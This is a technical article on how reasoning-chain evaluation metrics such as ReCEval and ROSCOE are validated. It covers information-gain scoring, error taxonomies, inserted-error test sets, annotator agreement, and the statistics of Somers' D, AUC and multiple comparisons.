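For each metric, ReCEval gives the chain the score of its lowest-scoring step. Prasad and colleagues also use these chain scores to choose among several sampled chains. The minimum suits correctness for the same reason it suits ROSCOE's consistency scores, and like those scores it tends to fall as chains get longer. It is harsher for informativeness, because one step that adds nothing brings the chain's score to about zero, whether the chain has three steps or twenty. An average would take the other steps into account.

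The minimum also affects chains that change direction. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models (2026)*, which concerns training models, warns that raw differences in likelihood can reward a chain for lowering the probability of an answer and then restoring it. If one step takes the probability from 0.2 to 0.05 and the next takes it to 0.5, the second step gains 2.30 nats, compared with 0.92 for going directly from 0.2 to 0.5. The paper's method credits only increases above the previous maximum, which reduces the second step's gain to 0.92.

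This trick would not work in ReCEval, because the chain's score would be the first step's −1.39. But a chain that contains a genuine failed attempt, followed by a switch to a better approach, can produce exactly the same numbers and would receive the same penalty. Recent reasoning models often work this way, and a metric that penalizes them for it measures tidiness more than quality.

### The apple chain again

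The table applies the formulas to the three-step chain that ends in 16. The probabilities are again invented, and the information-gain scores assume that the model's input includes the problem as well as the steps.

| Step | Intra-step entailment | Inter-step correctness | Probability of "16", before and after | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 apples, sold 5, 7 left | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.04 | −0.22 |
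| 2. Fresh apples sell faster | no premises | 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0 |
| 3. 7 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.04 → 0.90 | 3.11 |

Step 3, which contains the wrong sum, gets a high entailment score. Its premise is "7 + 8 = 16" and its conclusion is "the shop has 16 apples", so the conclusion follows if the premise is true. The error is in the premise, which the formula doesn't test. If the model had written "It had 7 and received 8, so it has 16", the error would have been in the inference, and the score might have been lower. The same wrong sum can therefore get quite different scores depending on how it is written.

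Step 2 is a single claim without premises, so its score depends on how the software handles such steps as well as on the formula. If the software supplies an empty premise, the entailment probability should be low, making step 2 the worst step in the chain. If the software skips the step, it passes. The contradiction test doesn't flag it in either case.

Inter-step correctness is lowest for step 3, but this is the same false alarm as in ROSCOE's Source-Consistency.

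Information gain is lowest for step 1, the only correct step, so anyone using the step scores to locate the error would pick the wrong step. The scores do still rank the faulty chain below a corrected one. Suppose the last step gave 15 instead, and the probability of "15" rose from 0.30 to 0.60 after step 1, stayed there after step 2, and rose to 0.95 after step 3. The gains would be 0.69, 0 and 0.46, and their minimum of 0 is higher than the faulty chain's minimum.

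### Knowledge that the text leaves out

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the text contains the knowledge needed for an inference, but people rarely write all of it down. "The order left on Tuesday and takes two days, so it arrives on Thursday" depends on Thursday being two days after Tuesday, which no one would bother to state. Strictly, the premises don't entail the conclusion, so the step's score depends on whether the entailment model learned the weekdays from its training data, which has nothing to do with the quality of the step.

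The assumption suits some datasets better than others. Entailment Bank, one of the datasets that Prasad and colleagues use, consists of science questions with trees of explicit premises and conclusions, so few premises are missing. An ordinary solution to a word problem may leave out much of what it relies on. The entailment score will then favour a chain that spells out trivial facts over a shorter one that a competent reader would find equally convincing. PVI penalises such gaps less, since T5-large may have been trained on chains with similar ones, but it also penalises unjustified leaps less if they resemble steps in the training chains.

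### Gain toward a wrong answer

The other limit is that gain is measured toward the chain's own answer, which may be wrong. The original apple chain was partly protected because its correct first step made 16 less likely. A chain that makes its mistake earlier and then reasons consistently lacks this protection. Suppose a model writes "12 − 5 = 8" and then "8 + 8 = 16", and the probability of "16" rises from 0.05 to 0.60 and then to 0.95. The gains are 2.48 and 0.46. A correct two-step solution, with probabilities for "15" of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, has gains of 0.69 and 0.46. Both chains have a minimum gain of 0.46, and the false subtraction has the largest gain of the four steps.

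Chen and colleagues describe the same behaviour in REV, where an explanation of a wrong answer can score positively if it adds new information supporting that answer. They see REV as a supplement to accuracy, not a replacement. Prasad and colleagues likewise define informativeness relative to the generated answer and use the correctness scores to judge validity. This division would work if those scores reliably caught false steps, but they can miss a false premise.

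Measuring the model's overall certainty doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that before step 3 of the original chain, the model gives 15 a probability of 0.60, 20 a probability of 0.36 and 16 a probability of 0.04. After the step, it gives 16 a probability of 0.90, 15 a probability of 0.06 and 20 a probability of 0.04. The entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, falls from 0.80 to 0.39 nats, so the model has become more certain. The gain is 3.11 toward the predicted answer, 16, but −2.30 toward the correct answer, 15. *Think or Not?* (2025) similarly uses one score for the general reduction in uncertainty and another for the gain toward the correct option.

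*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that falling entropy need not mean progress toward a correct answer. The paper also reports tests of sixteen open models on four sets of questions. In base models, which have had only general pretraining, falling entropy did not reliably accompany a rising probability of the correct answer. The link was generally stronger after further training, including fine-tuning on worked solutions, and could weaken on problems too hard for the model. This is mildly encouraging for ReCEval, since Prasad and colleagues fine-tune T5-large on correct chains. But the tests covered models assessing their own reasoning, not a small model assessing a larger one's, and many current problems are likely to be too hard for T5-large.

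If the correct answer is available, one can measure the gain toward that instead. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, train a "supervisor" model to predict the correct answer from partial chains. In one test, Llama-3-8B had to compute 3x, then 2y, then their sum, for numbers up to 100,000. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the average gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. Addition, the least accurate step, had by far the lowest gain. But tripling had a much higher gain than doubling despite being less accurate, so the size of a gain doesn't measure how often a step is right.

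Individual steps also vary a lot around averages like these. Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions in which every multiplication was wrong, and the average gain for multiplication was close to zero, as expected. When they classified single steps, the method flagged 95% of the wrong ones but also 62% of the right ones.

Ton and colleagues then used PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled the steps of solutions to competition problems. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect steps and −0.011 for neutral steps, a label that covers ambiguous or unhelpful steps. Incorrect steps therefore had a higher average gain than neutral ones, even though gain was measured toward the right answer. On a balanced set without the neutral steps, their method caught 84% of the incorrect steps and wrongly flagged 37% of the correct ones. It used the correct answer, which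 ReCEval does not have.

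## Building the labelled test set: error types, annotators and inserted errors

Besides human labels and inserted errors, researchers can test a metric against final answers, treating a wrong answer as a sign of bad reasoning. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether individual steps are correct.

### Answer accuracy as the label

*TRACE*, a metric presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, was for example checked against answers. It divides a chain into parts such as claims, supporting evidence and self-checks, and measures whether they connect logically. The categories come from Toulmin's theory of argument and Flavell's work on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. On about 26,300 question-and-answer samples from seven reasoning models, the score correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

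Well-built arguments and right answers therefore tend to occur together. The paper concludes that sound reasoning leads to better answers, but a correlation can't establish this, since easy questions may produce both.

A more basic problem is that the answer label counts every chain with a right answer as good. In Zheng and colleagues' study, more than half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems contained a faulty step, so a metric that flagged every faulty step would disagree with the answer label on those solutions. A metric that ignored the reasoning and only predicted whether the answer was right could score higher.

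The test also doesn't match the intended use. *TRACE* targets open-ended questions, which have no answer key, but checking a score against accuracy requires questions that have one. The paper reports that the score worked better than accuracy alone as a training reward, which supports the score but doesn't show which errors it detects.

### Nine types of error

Human labels can show this, provided the annotators agree on what counts as an error. Golovneva and colleagues drew up a list of nine error types by looking for mistakes in reasoning chains. They had GPT-3 write some of the chains to explain its answers to logic and commonsense questions, and took the rest from another team's published work. The table gives an example of each type, adapted from theirs, and paraphrases the yes/no question that annotators answered.

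| Error type | Example | Question for the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "He eats 4 pieces of gum a day and lasts 30 days" | Is the grammar faulty or the language unnatural? |
| Factuality | Anakin caught 10 fish, but the chain names Locsin. | Does the step contradict the problem while discussing the same things? |
| Hallucination | Two players order vegetarian meals, "for a total of 2 ounces of meat". | Does it add information that is not in the problem and is irrelevant or wrong? |
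| Redundancy | A puzzle states that Bob is cold and asks whether he is. The chain cites rules about blue and round things. | Does it contain true information that the answer doesn't need? |
| Repetition | One step works out that Parker chews 120 pieces of gum a month, and the next states it again. | Does it repeat or paraphrase an earlier step? |
| Missing step | The question asks for pairs of legs on a farm, and the chain counts legs without halving the total. | Does the chain lack a step that would make it well supported? |
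| Coherency | All the graphite is inside the reactor, and then some is outside. | Does the step contradict earlier statements, or draw a conclusion without enough support? |
| Commonsense | Two children need 10 diaper changes a day and Jordan's wife does half. The chain gives Jordan 10 + 5 = 15. | Does it get general knowledge about the world wrong? |
| Arithmetic | 20 × 20 = 40 | Is the calculation wrong, leaving aside mistakes from earlier steps? |

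The annotators also rated each chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence. Quality covers whether the chain answers the question and justifies the answer. Coherence covers only whether the chain makes sense, so a clear explanation that misses the point of the question can still get a 5.

Details of the wording affect what the labels mean. The list defines coherency errors as steps that contradict each other or don't form a cohesive story, but the question put to annotators also covers conclusions without enough support. Many steps with this label may therefore contradict nothing, and a score that detects only contradictions would miss them. The arithmetic question covers each step in isolation, so if a chain contains "12 − 5 = 8" and then "8 + 8 = 16", only the first step has an arithmetic error.

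### The chains and their errors

Golovneva and colleagues collected labels for 965 chains from five datasets. DROP contains questions about a paragraph that require counting, adding or sorting. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and CosmosQA and SemEval test commonsense understanding of short everyday stories. The GSM8K chains came from a published collection, and GPT-3 generated the rest from prompts containing a few worked examples.

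The next table shows how many chains in each set have at least one error of each type.

| Error type | DROP (210 chains) | GSM8K (200) | e-SNLI (151) | CosmosQA (195) | SemEval (209) | All (965) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 109 | 81 | 40 | 99 | 67 | 396 |
| Factuality | 19 | 56 | 15 | 44 | 31 | 165 |
| Coherency | 20 | 57 | 17 | 48 | 17 | 159 |
| Redundancy | 25 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 86 |
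| Commonsense | 3 | 58 | 5 | 18 | 1 | 85 |
| Grammar | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 31 |
| Hallucination | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 27 |
| Repetition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Missing steps are the error that annotators marked most often in every set, and they affect 41% of all chains. They are also the error that reference-free metrics are least suited to find, because these metrics can score only the text that is there. Prasad and colleagues left missing steps out of their tests on Entailment Bank for this reason, and ReCEval's results on GSM8K and DROP don't cover them either. The published results therefore don't measure how well ReCEval detects missing steps.

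Only seven GSM8K chains contain an arithmetic error, and only two contain a repetition. A correlation for repetition on GSM8K therefore depends entirely on where those two chains rank, and Prasad and colleagues warn that such an imbalance can produce spurious correlations. So few arithmetic errors are a little surprising in answers to mathematics problems. The models seem to have chosen the wrong calculation or misread the problem far more often than they miscalculated.

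The chains are also short. According to Prasad and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the DROP chains have more than one step. The rest have only one step, so scores such as Repetition-Step and Self-Consistency have no pair of steps to compare. A one-sentence explanation is also likely to leave out some of the reasoning, which may help explain why more than half of the DROP chains have a missing step.

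At least one prompt contained faulty reasoning. In a worked example for e-SNLI, the text describes tomato sauce as a common sauce for pasta, and the claim to check is that people rarely put it on pasta. The example's explanation rejects the claim because the sauce "is made of peppers", which is false and irrelevant. GPT-3 may have imitated such examples, so its errors here are not necessarily typical even of GPT-3. They are an even less reliable guide to current models, and later studies have had to collect new labels.

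### Where the types overlap

Several of the official examples are as ambiguous as the remark about fresh apples. The "2 ounces of meat" could count as a commonsense error as well as a hallucination, because it is general knowledge that vegetarian meals contain no meat. In the diaper example, the sum 10 + 5 = 15 is right, but the step adds the wife's share when it should subtract it to find Jordan's. Golovneva and colleagues class this as a commonsense error, but it could as easily be a logical one.

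One chain can also have several types of error. The GSM8K column adds up to 286, so even if every chain were faulty, the average would be more than one type per chain. Factuality, coherency and commonsense errors occur in almost the same number of GSM8K chains, but the totals don't show how much these sets of chains overlap. If they largely overlap, a metric that responds to only one of the three types will appear to detect all three.

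A label's meaning can also change when another team reuses it. Golovneva and colleagues asked annotators to mark a hallucination if the added information was irrelevant *or* wrong. In Prasad and colleagues' glossary, a hallucination may be irrelevant but makes the step wrong, so they expect their correctness scores to detect it. "Fresh apples sell faster" fits the first definition but not clearly the second. The human labels follow the first definition, so they probably include some harmless remarks that a correctness score should not penalise.

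Merging related error types, such as redundancy with repetition and factuality with hallucination, would make the labels more reliable but would give less detail about what each metric detects. The 1-to-5 quality rating doesn't require annotators to distinguish error types, but it combines reasoning, clarity and the final answer in one number.

### How reliable are the labels?

Golovneva and colleagues used experts because they had struggled to get accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even when paying more than $30 an hour on average. The experts averaged 754 seconds per session of up to five chains, or just over two and a half minutes per chain.

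The team's account of the annotation omits both the level of agreement between annotators and the number of people who labelled each chain. This is a serious gap because, when a metric disagrees with the labels, either may be wrong, and a second set of labels would help to tell which. At the reported pace, labelling all 965 chains once takes about 40 hours, so having a second person label 100 of them would have added only about four hours.

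Annotators will probably disagree. Whether a step is missing depends on how much the reader thinks a chain should spell out, and annotators will differ on that. Even Zheng and colleagues' experts, who only had to find the first error, often could not agree.

Percentage agreement alone does not show whether annotators identify the same errors, because most types of error are rare. Suppose two annotators each find arithmetic errors in seven of 200 chains, with no chain in common. They disagree on 14 chains and agree on the other 186, or 93%, without agreeing on a single error. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it would be close to 0 here.

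### Inserting errors with a program

Inserted errors don't require annotators to agree, because the researchers know exactly what the program changed. Golovneva and colleagues took correct chains from six datasets of science questions, logic puzzles, commonsense questions and mathematics, and altered half of them. Each chain has a yes/no label for whether the program changed it.

They used twelve rules, four of them only for mathematics. The table applies the rules to a correct version of the apple chain:

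> Step 1: The shop sold 5 apples, so it has 12 − 5 = 7 left.
>
> Step 2: It then received 8 apples.
>
> Step 3: 7 + 8 = 15, so the shop has 15 apples.

| Rule | Intended error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step | Repetition | Step 2 appears twice. |
| Remove a step | Missing step | Step 1 disappears. |
| Shuffle the steps | Coherency | The order becomes 3, 1, 2. |
| Swap a step | Coherency | The order becomes 2, 1, 3. |
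| Negate a step | Factuality | "It then did not receive 8 apples." |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | A step from another problem follows step 3. |
| Grammar error | Grammar | "The shop 5 apples, so it has 12 − 5 = 7 left." |
| Semantic change | Factuality | A name changes, as from "Anakin" to "Locsin" in another chain. |
| Shuffle numbers | Arithmetic and others | "The shop sold 8 apples, so it has 7 − 15 = 5 left." |
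| Shuffle operations | Arithmetic and others | "12 + 5 = 7" and "7 − 8 = 15" |
| Random number | Arithmetic and others | "7 + 8 = 31" |
| Random operation | Arithmetic and others | "7 × 8 = 15" |

These rules can produce thousands of examples of an error that is rare in human-labelled sets. They also let researchers see which kinds of change lower a score, which is difficult with a mixture of natural errors.

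But the label only shows that a chain was changed, and some changes don't introduce errors. One Entailment Bank chain about the apparent motion of stars begins by stating that the earth is a celestial object and then that a star is one too. Swapping these two steps doesn't affect the argument, but the label would count the result as faulty, so a metric that correctly ignored the swap would be rated lower.

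Inserted errors also differ from real ones in how they affect the rest of the chain. If a program changes the first step to "12 − 5 = 8" but leaves the third step as "7 + 8 = 15", the two steps no longer agree, and a contradiction score can detect the mismatch. A model that makes the same mistake will usually carry it forward and write "8 + 8 = 16", which leaves no mismatch between the steps. Good results on inserted errors may therefore overstate how well a metric detects models' own mistakes.

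The program alters only half of the chains, so researchers compare altered solutions to some problems with unaltered solutions to others, and the problems may differ in wording and length. Scoring the same chain before and after the change would isolate the effect of the error. The test also favours ROSCOE's fine-tuned embeddings, whose training included the same kinds of change, although on separate examples.

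### EB-challenge: errors that leave the quoted facts alone

Prasad and colleagues noticed that some inserted errors are easy to find without understanding the reasoning. Chains in Entailment Bank quote many facts word for word from the problem. If the program changes a quoted fact, the sentence no longer matches its source, and any metric that compares the chain with the problem will show lower similarity. The metric then appears to detect faulty reasoning when it has only detected the mismatch.

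Their alternative, EB-challenge, alters only intermediate conclusions, which the problem does not state. One correct chain reads "Moon orbits planets and earth is a kind of planet, so moon orbits earth", then explains the orbit by gravity. The original rules might change "earth is a kind of planet" to "earth is not a planet". EB-challenge keeps both facts and changes the conclusion to "so moon does not orbit earth".

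For this chain, a score from ROSCOE's semantic similarity family fell from 0.86 to 0.24 after the first change, but only to 0.67 after the second. ReCEval's correctness score within the step fell from 0.91 to 0.21 after the first change and to 0.25 after the second. In a second example, about classifying galaxies by shape, the ROSCOE score fell from 0.89 to 0.31 when an irrelevant sentence replaced a quoted fact, and to 0.58 when one replaced a conclusion. These two examples illustrate how the shortcut works, but they are weak evidence.

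Other changes make the errors more realistic:

- Hallucinated text comes from the distractors that Entailment Bank supplies for each problem, so it shares more words with the problem than a sentence from an unrelated chain would.
- Swaps exchange a conclusion with one of the facts it depends on. This avoids harmless swaps like the one about stars.
- Some chains contain a paraphrase of an earlier step, and others an irrelevant but true sentence, in addition to the usual word-for-word repetitions.

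Each chain has only one error, so it is easier than in GSM8K to tell what affected a score. The set has no missing-step or grammar errors.

EB-challenge is a better test of reasoning than the original, but it suits ReCEval, the metric its creators were proposing. The altered moon step draws the wrong conclusion from two stated premises, an error that ReCEval's entailment score tests for and ROSCOE's scores don't. A high score on EB-challenge is no evidence that ReCEval detects other mistakes, such as false premises.

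### Faults in the supposedly correct chains

Inserting errors to build a test set also requires the unaltered chains to be sound, and some aren't. Golovneva and colleagues give an example of a reference solution to a logic puzzle in which, under one rule, the cow is round if something sees the squirrel and the squirrel eats the cow. The solution shows that the squirrel eats the cow, then concludes that the cow is round without establishing that anything sees the squirrel. That fact follows from the puzzle's other rules, so the conclusion is right, but a strict annotator would mark a missing step.

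*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) measured how often such faults occur in another dataset, P-FOLIO. It contains logic problems with solutions by human annotators, who listed the premises or earlier steps behind each conclusion. The language model o3-mini translated each conclusion into formal logic, and the theorem prover Z3 checked whether the listed support entailed it. Of the 386 solutions, 202 (52.3%) passed every check.

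This figure makes human reasoning look much worse than it was. Some solutions failed because a step referred to an earlier one that was missing from the released data, or because the available formal vocabulary could not express a step. Of the 1,305 steps Z3 checked, 230 did not follow from their listed support, but 191 of those followed from the full set of premises. In those 191 steps, the annotator had cited the wrong premises or too few.

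Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand. They attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to bad translations and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's own formal annotations. In one of the human errors, one premise was that the song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that neither was true. But the premise rules out only the combination, so it doesn't establish that the song isn't from the 12th century.

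The 21 confirmed errors are 1.6% of the checked steps and affect at most 21 solutions, or about 5%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since 143 steps had no usable translation, and in a sample of 50 steps that passed, four translations were not faithful to the original. ROSCOE and ReCEval did not use P-FOLIO, so these rates don't apply directly to their data. If their correct chains have a similar error rate, outright errors should have only a small effect on a validation. Incomplete support could matter more, because ReCEval's entailment score may be low for a correct step that leaves out a premise, and the validation will count that low score as a false alarm.

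### Labelling only what a judge has flagged

Marking every step takes a lot of time when chains are long. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed records of language models handling customer-service requests and data-science coding tasks. They needed about 20 minutes per customer-service record and 30 minutes per coding record, even though they only had to check steps that language-model judges had already flagged as wrong.

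For each flag, the annotator decided whether the judge was right, had found a real error but explained it badly, or should not have flagged the step. Three annotators independently labelled the first 15 records and reached an alpha of about 0.78, which is good agreement, though on a small sample. One person then labelled each remaining record. The annotators accepted the location of about 88% of the strongest judge's flags, and both the location and the explanation of about 65%.

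These percentages measure precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, but not recall, the share of wrong steps that the judge flags. Suppose a record has 100 steps, 20 of them wrong, and a judge flags ten steps, nine of which are wrong. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is 45% because it missed 11 errors. An annotator who checks only the ten flagged steps can calculate the judge's precision but not its recall, because they don't see the errors it missed. A judge that flagged one obvious error and missed the other 19 would have 100% precision.

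Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours precision over recall. Annotators saw only records in which a judge had flagged at least one error, so the dataset omits any record whose errors every judge missed. Reading the judge's explanation first may also have made annotators more willing to accept its verdict.

Labels of this kind are of limited use for validating a different metric. If a new metric gives a low score to a step that no judge flagged, no label shows whether the step is a missed error or a false alarm. If people also labelled a random sample of unflagged steps, including some from records with no flags, researchers could estimate recall without labelling every step.

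## Measuring agreement between scores and labels

ROSCOE and ReCEval both use Somers' D, a rank correlation, to measure how well a metric's scores agree with the human labels. Somers' D depends only on the order of the scores, so a metric that gives every sound chain 0.99 and every faulty one 0.98 gets a perfect result.

### Somers' D

Suppose a metric gives three error-free chains the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two faulty chains 0.7 and 0.4. These form six pairs of one error-free chain and one faulty chain. The error-free chain scores higher in five pairs and lower in the sixth (0.6 against 0.7). D is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

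The general definition uses Kendall's tau, an older rank correlation. With X as the label and Y as the score, it is:

D(Y|X) = τ(X,Y) / τ(X,X)

Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs, including those with the same label. The statistics package SAS defines a pair as concordant if the item with the larger X also has the larger Y, and discordant if it has the smaller Y. Here X is the label, 1 for an error-free chain and 0 for a faulty one, and Y is the score. The five chains form ten pairs, of which five are concordant, one is discordant and four have equal labels, so τ(X,Y) is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. Comparing the labels with themselves gives six concordant pairs out of ten, so τ(X,X) is 0.6, and 0.4/0.6 is again 0.67. The R function in sostools' *R/somers_d.R* (2022) computes this in one step by dividing concordant minus discordant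 pairs by the number of pairs that differ on X.

Swapping the two variables can change D. If the scores were X and the labels Y, the denominator would be all ten pairs, because no two scores are equal, and D would be 0.4. The variables are easy to swap by mistake in software. Golovneva and colleagues computed their correlations with the Python library SciPy, whose example puts the explanatory variable in the rows of the table and the dependent variable in the columns. For a validation, the human label belongs in the rows.

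Golovneva and colleagues preferred D to Kendall's tau because tied labels lower the maximum value tau can reach. Yes/no labels produce many ties, especially when errors are rare. A common variant, tau-b, only partly corrects for ties. The table shows the highest values a perfect metric could reach on the 200 annotated GSM8K chains if no two scores were equal.

| Error type | Faulty chains | Highest tau | Highest tau-b | Highest D |
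|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 8 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Repetition | 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

With tau-b, a perfect detector of hallucinations would score 0.28, the same as a detector of missing steps whose D is only 0.40. D removes this distortion, so results for common and rare errors are comparable, at least in scale.

### From D to AUC

For a yes/no label, D is a rescaled version of a more familiar measure, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen error-free chain scores above a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half. Let there be n₁ faulty and n₀ error-free chains, and let R, W and T be the numbers of mixed pairs in the right order, in the wrong order and tied. Then:

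AUC = (R + T/2) / (n₁n₀)

D = (R − W) / (n₁n₀)

Every mixed pair is right, wrong or tied, so n₁n₀ = R + W + T. Doubling the AUC and subtracting 1 gives (2R + T − R − W − T)/(n₁n₀), which simplifies to (R − W)/(n₁n₀). Therefore, D = 2 × AUC − 1. In the example, the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUC is easier to interpret than D. A D of 0.25 corresponds to an AUC of 0.625, which means that, given one faulty chain and one without errors, the metric would pick the better one 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A D of 0.5 corresponds to 75%, and a D of 0.8 to 90%. A negative D means faulty chains tend to score higher. As Golovneva and colleagues point out, a D of 1 means that some threshold completely separates the two groups in that dataset.

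When researchers compute D for one type of error, the "error-free" group contains every chain without that error, including chains with other errors. Suppose 8 of 200 chains contain a hallucination, 92 contain only other errors and 100 are sound. A metric that gave all 100 faulty chains the same low score and all the sound ones a high score would separate faulty chains from sound ones perfectly. But its D for hallucinations would be only 100/192, or 0.52, because it scores hallucinations the same as other errors. A middling D for a single error type may therefore come from a metric that is good at finding errors in general.

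### Ratings from 1 to 5

D also works with ordered labels, such as the annotators' 1-to-5 rating of overall quality. The denominator is then the number of pairs with different labels. Golovneva and colleagues used D this way with the number of inserted errors, from one to three, as the label. Prasad and colleagues report a D of 0.36 between ReCEval's correctness scores and the quality ratings on GSM8K. If no scores tie, the metric puts (1 + 0.36)/2, or 68%, of the differently rated pairs in the right order. D counts a mix-up between a 4 and a 5 the same as one between a 1 and a 5.

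If scores do tie, the same D can describe a very different metric. Suppose half of the differently rated pairs have equal scores. To reach a D of 0.36, the metric must then order 43% of all these pairs correctly and 7% wrongly, so it is right on 86% of the pairs it orders. This matters for language-model judges such as *SocREval*, which asks GPT-4 for a whole number from 1 to 5, so many of its scores are bound to be equal. A judge and an embedding score with the same D may differ a lot in how many pairs they order and what share of those they order correctly.

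### When only a few chains are faulty

Even a metric whose scores have nothing to do with the labels will rarely get a D of exactly zero. By luck, the faulty chains may be near the bottom of its ranking or near the top. The standard deviation of these chance values is:

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (3n₁n₀)]

The formula follows from the variance of the Mann–Whitney statistic, which counts correctly ordered pairs. If n₀ is much larger than n₁, the result is close to 1/√(3n₁), so it depends far more on the number of faulty chains than on the size of the dataset. The next table applies the formula to GSM8K, and its last column gives the values that an uninformative metric would exceed, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

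| Error type | Faulty chains of 200 | Standard deviation of D | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.08 | ±0.16 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.09 | ±0.18 |
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.17 | ±0.33 |
| Hallucination | 8 | 0.21 | ±0.41 |
| Repetition | 2 | 0.41 | about ±0.8 |

A D of 0.25 is therefore good evidence of some association for missing steps, but hardly any evidence of one for hallucinations. The approximation is poor for repetition because D doesn't follow a bell curve with only two faulty chains.

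Two chains are also too few because relabeling one of them can change D a lot. Each faulty chain gets a value from 1, if it ranks below all the error-free chains, to −1, if it ranks above all of them, and D is the average of these values. If one of the two repetitive chains is at the bottom of the ranking and the other is at the top, D is 0. If an annotator then decides that the top one doesn't repeat itself, D becomes 1.

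The highest value in ReCEval's GSM8K table is a D of 0.98 between ROSCOE's logical scores and repetition errors. It comes from Self-Consistency, and Golovneva and colleagues list it in their detailed results as 0.980, without the mark they use for p-values below 0.05. Their summary omits non-significant values, so it leaves this one out and gives 0.345 for Self-Consistency on GSM8K, the result for factuality errors.

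The missing significance mark is due more to the test than to the score. SciPy computes the p-value for D with a large-sample formula, which gives about 0.15 for two faulty chains among 200 even when D is exactly 1, so no metric could have reached significance. Counting the possible rankings directly gives a much smaller p-value. If no scores tie, a D of 0.98 means that 4 of the 396 mixed pairs are in the wrong order. Of the 19,900 ways to place two faulty chains in a ranking of 200, only nine put four or fewer pairs in the wrong order, so a random ranking would do as well about once in 2,200 tries.

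That would be convincing if someone had chosen this score and error type in advance. But the detailed GSM8K results cover 207 combinations of 23 ROSCOE score versions and nine error types, and the chance that a result this unlikely appears among them could be as high as 9%. Even if the association is real, two chains from one model are very little evidence of how the score would do on the next hundred repetitions.

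Small differences between metrics are even weaker evidence. For hallucinations on GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues report 0.28 for ReCEval's correctness scores and 0.25 for the best ROSCOE family, and mark the higher value as the better result. The 8 faulty chains and 192 others form 1,536 mixed pairs, so reversing the order of about 23 of them would close the gap of 0.03. Moving a single faulty chain 23 places in the ranking would be enough. A standard approximation for the AUC gives a 95% interval around 0.28 of roughly −0.14 to 0.70.

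### The best of many scores

ROSCOE has eleven reference-free scores. The table shows what D a researcher could expect on GSM8K if all eleven were pure, independent noise and only the highest D was reported. Real scores overlap, so eleven of them may carry only as much independent noise as five. For this reason, the table also gives the average highest D among five noise scores.

| Error type | Average D of one noise score | Average best of 5 | Average best of 11 |
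|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step (81 chains) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination (8 chains) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Repetition (2 chains) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

If eleven scores were pure noise, the best of them would on average get 0.33 for hallucinations, more than the 0.28 and 0.25 that Prasad and colleagues report for the two suites. A single noise score has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 0.41, but the best of eleven has a 24% chance.

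The main summaries in both papers select in this way. Golovneva and colleagues report the highest D for each family of scores on each dataset, taken across all scores in the family and all error types. They apply the same rule to older metrics such as BERTScore, but this favors families with more scores. Each older metric is a single score with nine chances at a high D, one per error type, while ROSCOE's alignment family has four scores and therefore 36 chances. If every result were independent noise, an older metric would produce at least one significant positive result 20% of the time, and the alignment family 60% of the time.

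Leaving out the non-significant values makes the problem worse in one respect, because a correlation with an error found in few chains has to be large to be significant. In the detailed GSM8K results, the smallest marked value is 0.18 for missing steps but 0.50 for hallucinations. A maximum over the marked values therefore tends to come from a rare error. The highest figure in the whole summary is 0.799, on e-SNLI, for the alignment family computed with the general sentence model all-mpnet-base-v2. This is the correlation between Repetition-Token, a score meant to find repeated steps, and hallucinations, which annotators found in four of the 151 chains. The same family's 0.500 on GSM8K is also Repetition-Token's correlation with hallucinations, which were found in eight chains. Repetition-Token may really respond to something in those chains, but few readers of the summary would guess that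 these figures depend on so few hallucinations.

Reporting only the maximum also hides failures. On DROP, the summary value for Info-Step with the fine-tuned embeddings is 0.500, its result for factuality errors. For redundancy, the same score has a D of −0.581, so it ranks a redundant chain above a non-redundant one about 79% of the time. This matters to anyone using Info-Step to pick good chains, but it appears only in the detailed results.

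Prasad and colleagues report the highest correlation among the variants of each metric, separately for each error type, so the resulting row in the table doesn't describe any single score a user could compute. On the development part of EB-challenge, the entailment score within a step had a D of 0.71 for hallucinations and 0.84 for negations, while the contradiction score between steps had 0.14 and 0.90. Taking the higher value for each error type gives 0.71 and 0.90, but neither score achieves both. A user with an unlabelled chain doesn't know which error to look for, and so doesn't know which score to trust. Luck is a lesser concern here, since differences this large agree with what the formulas predict.

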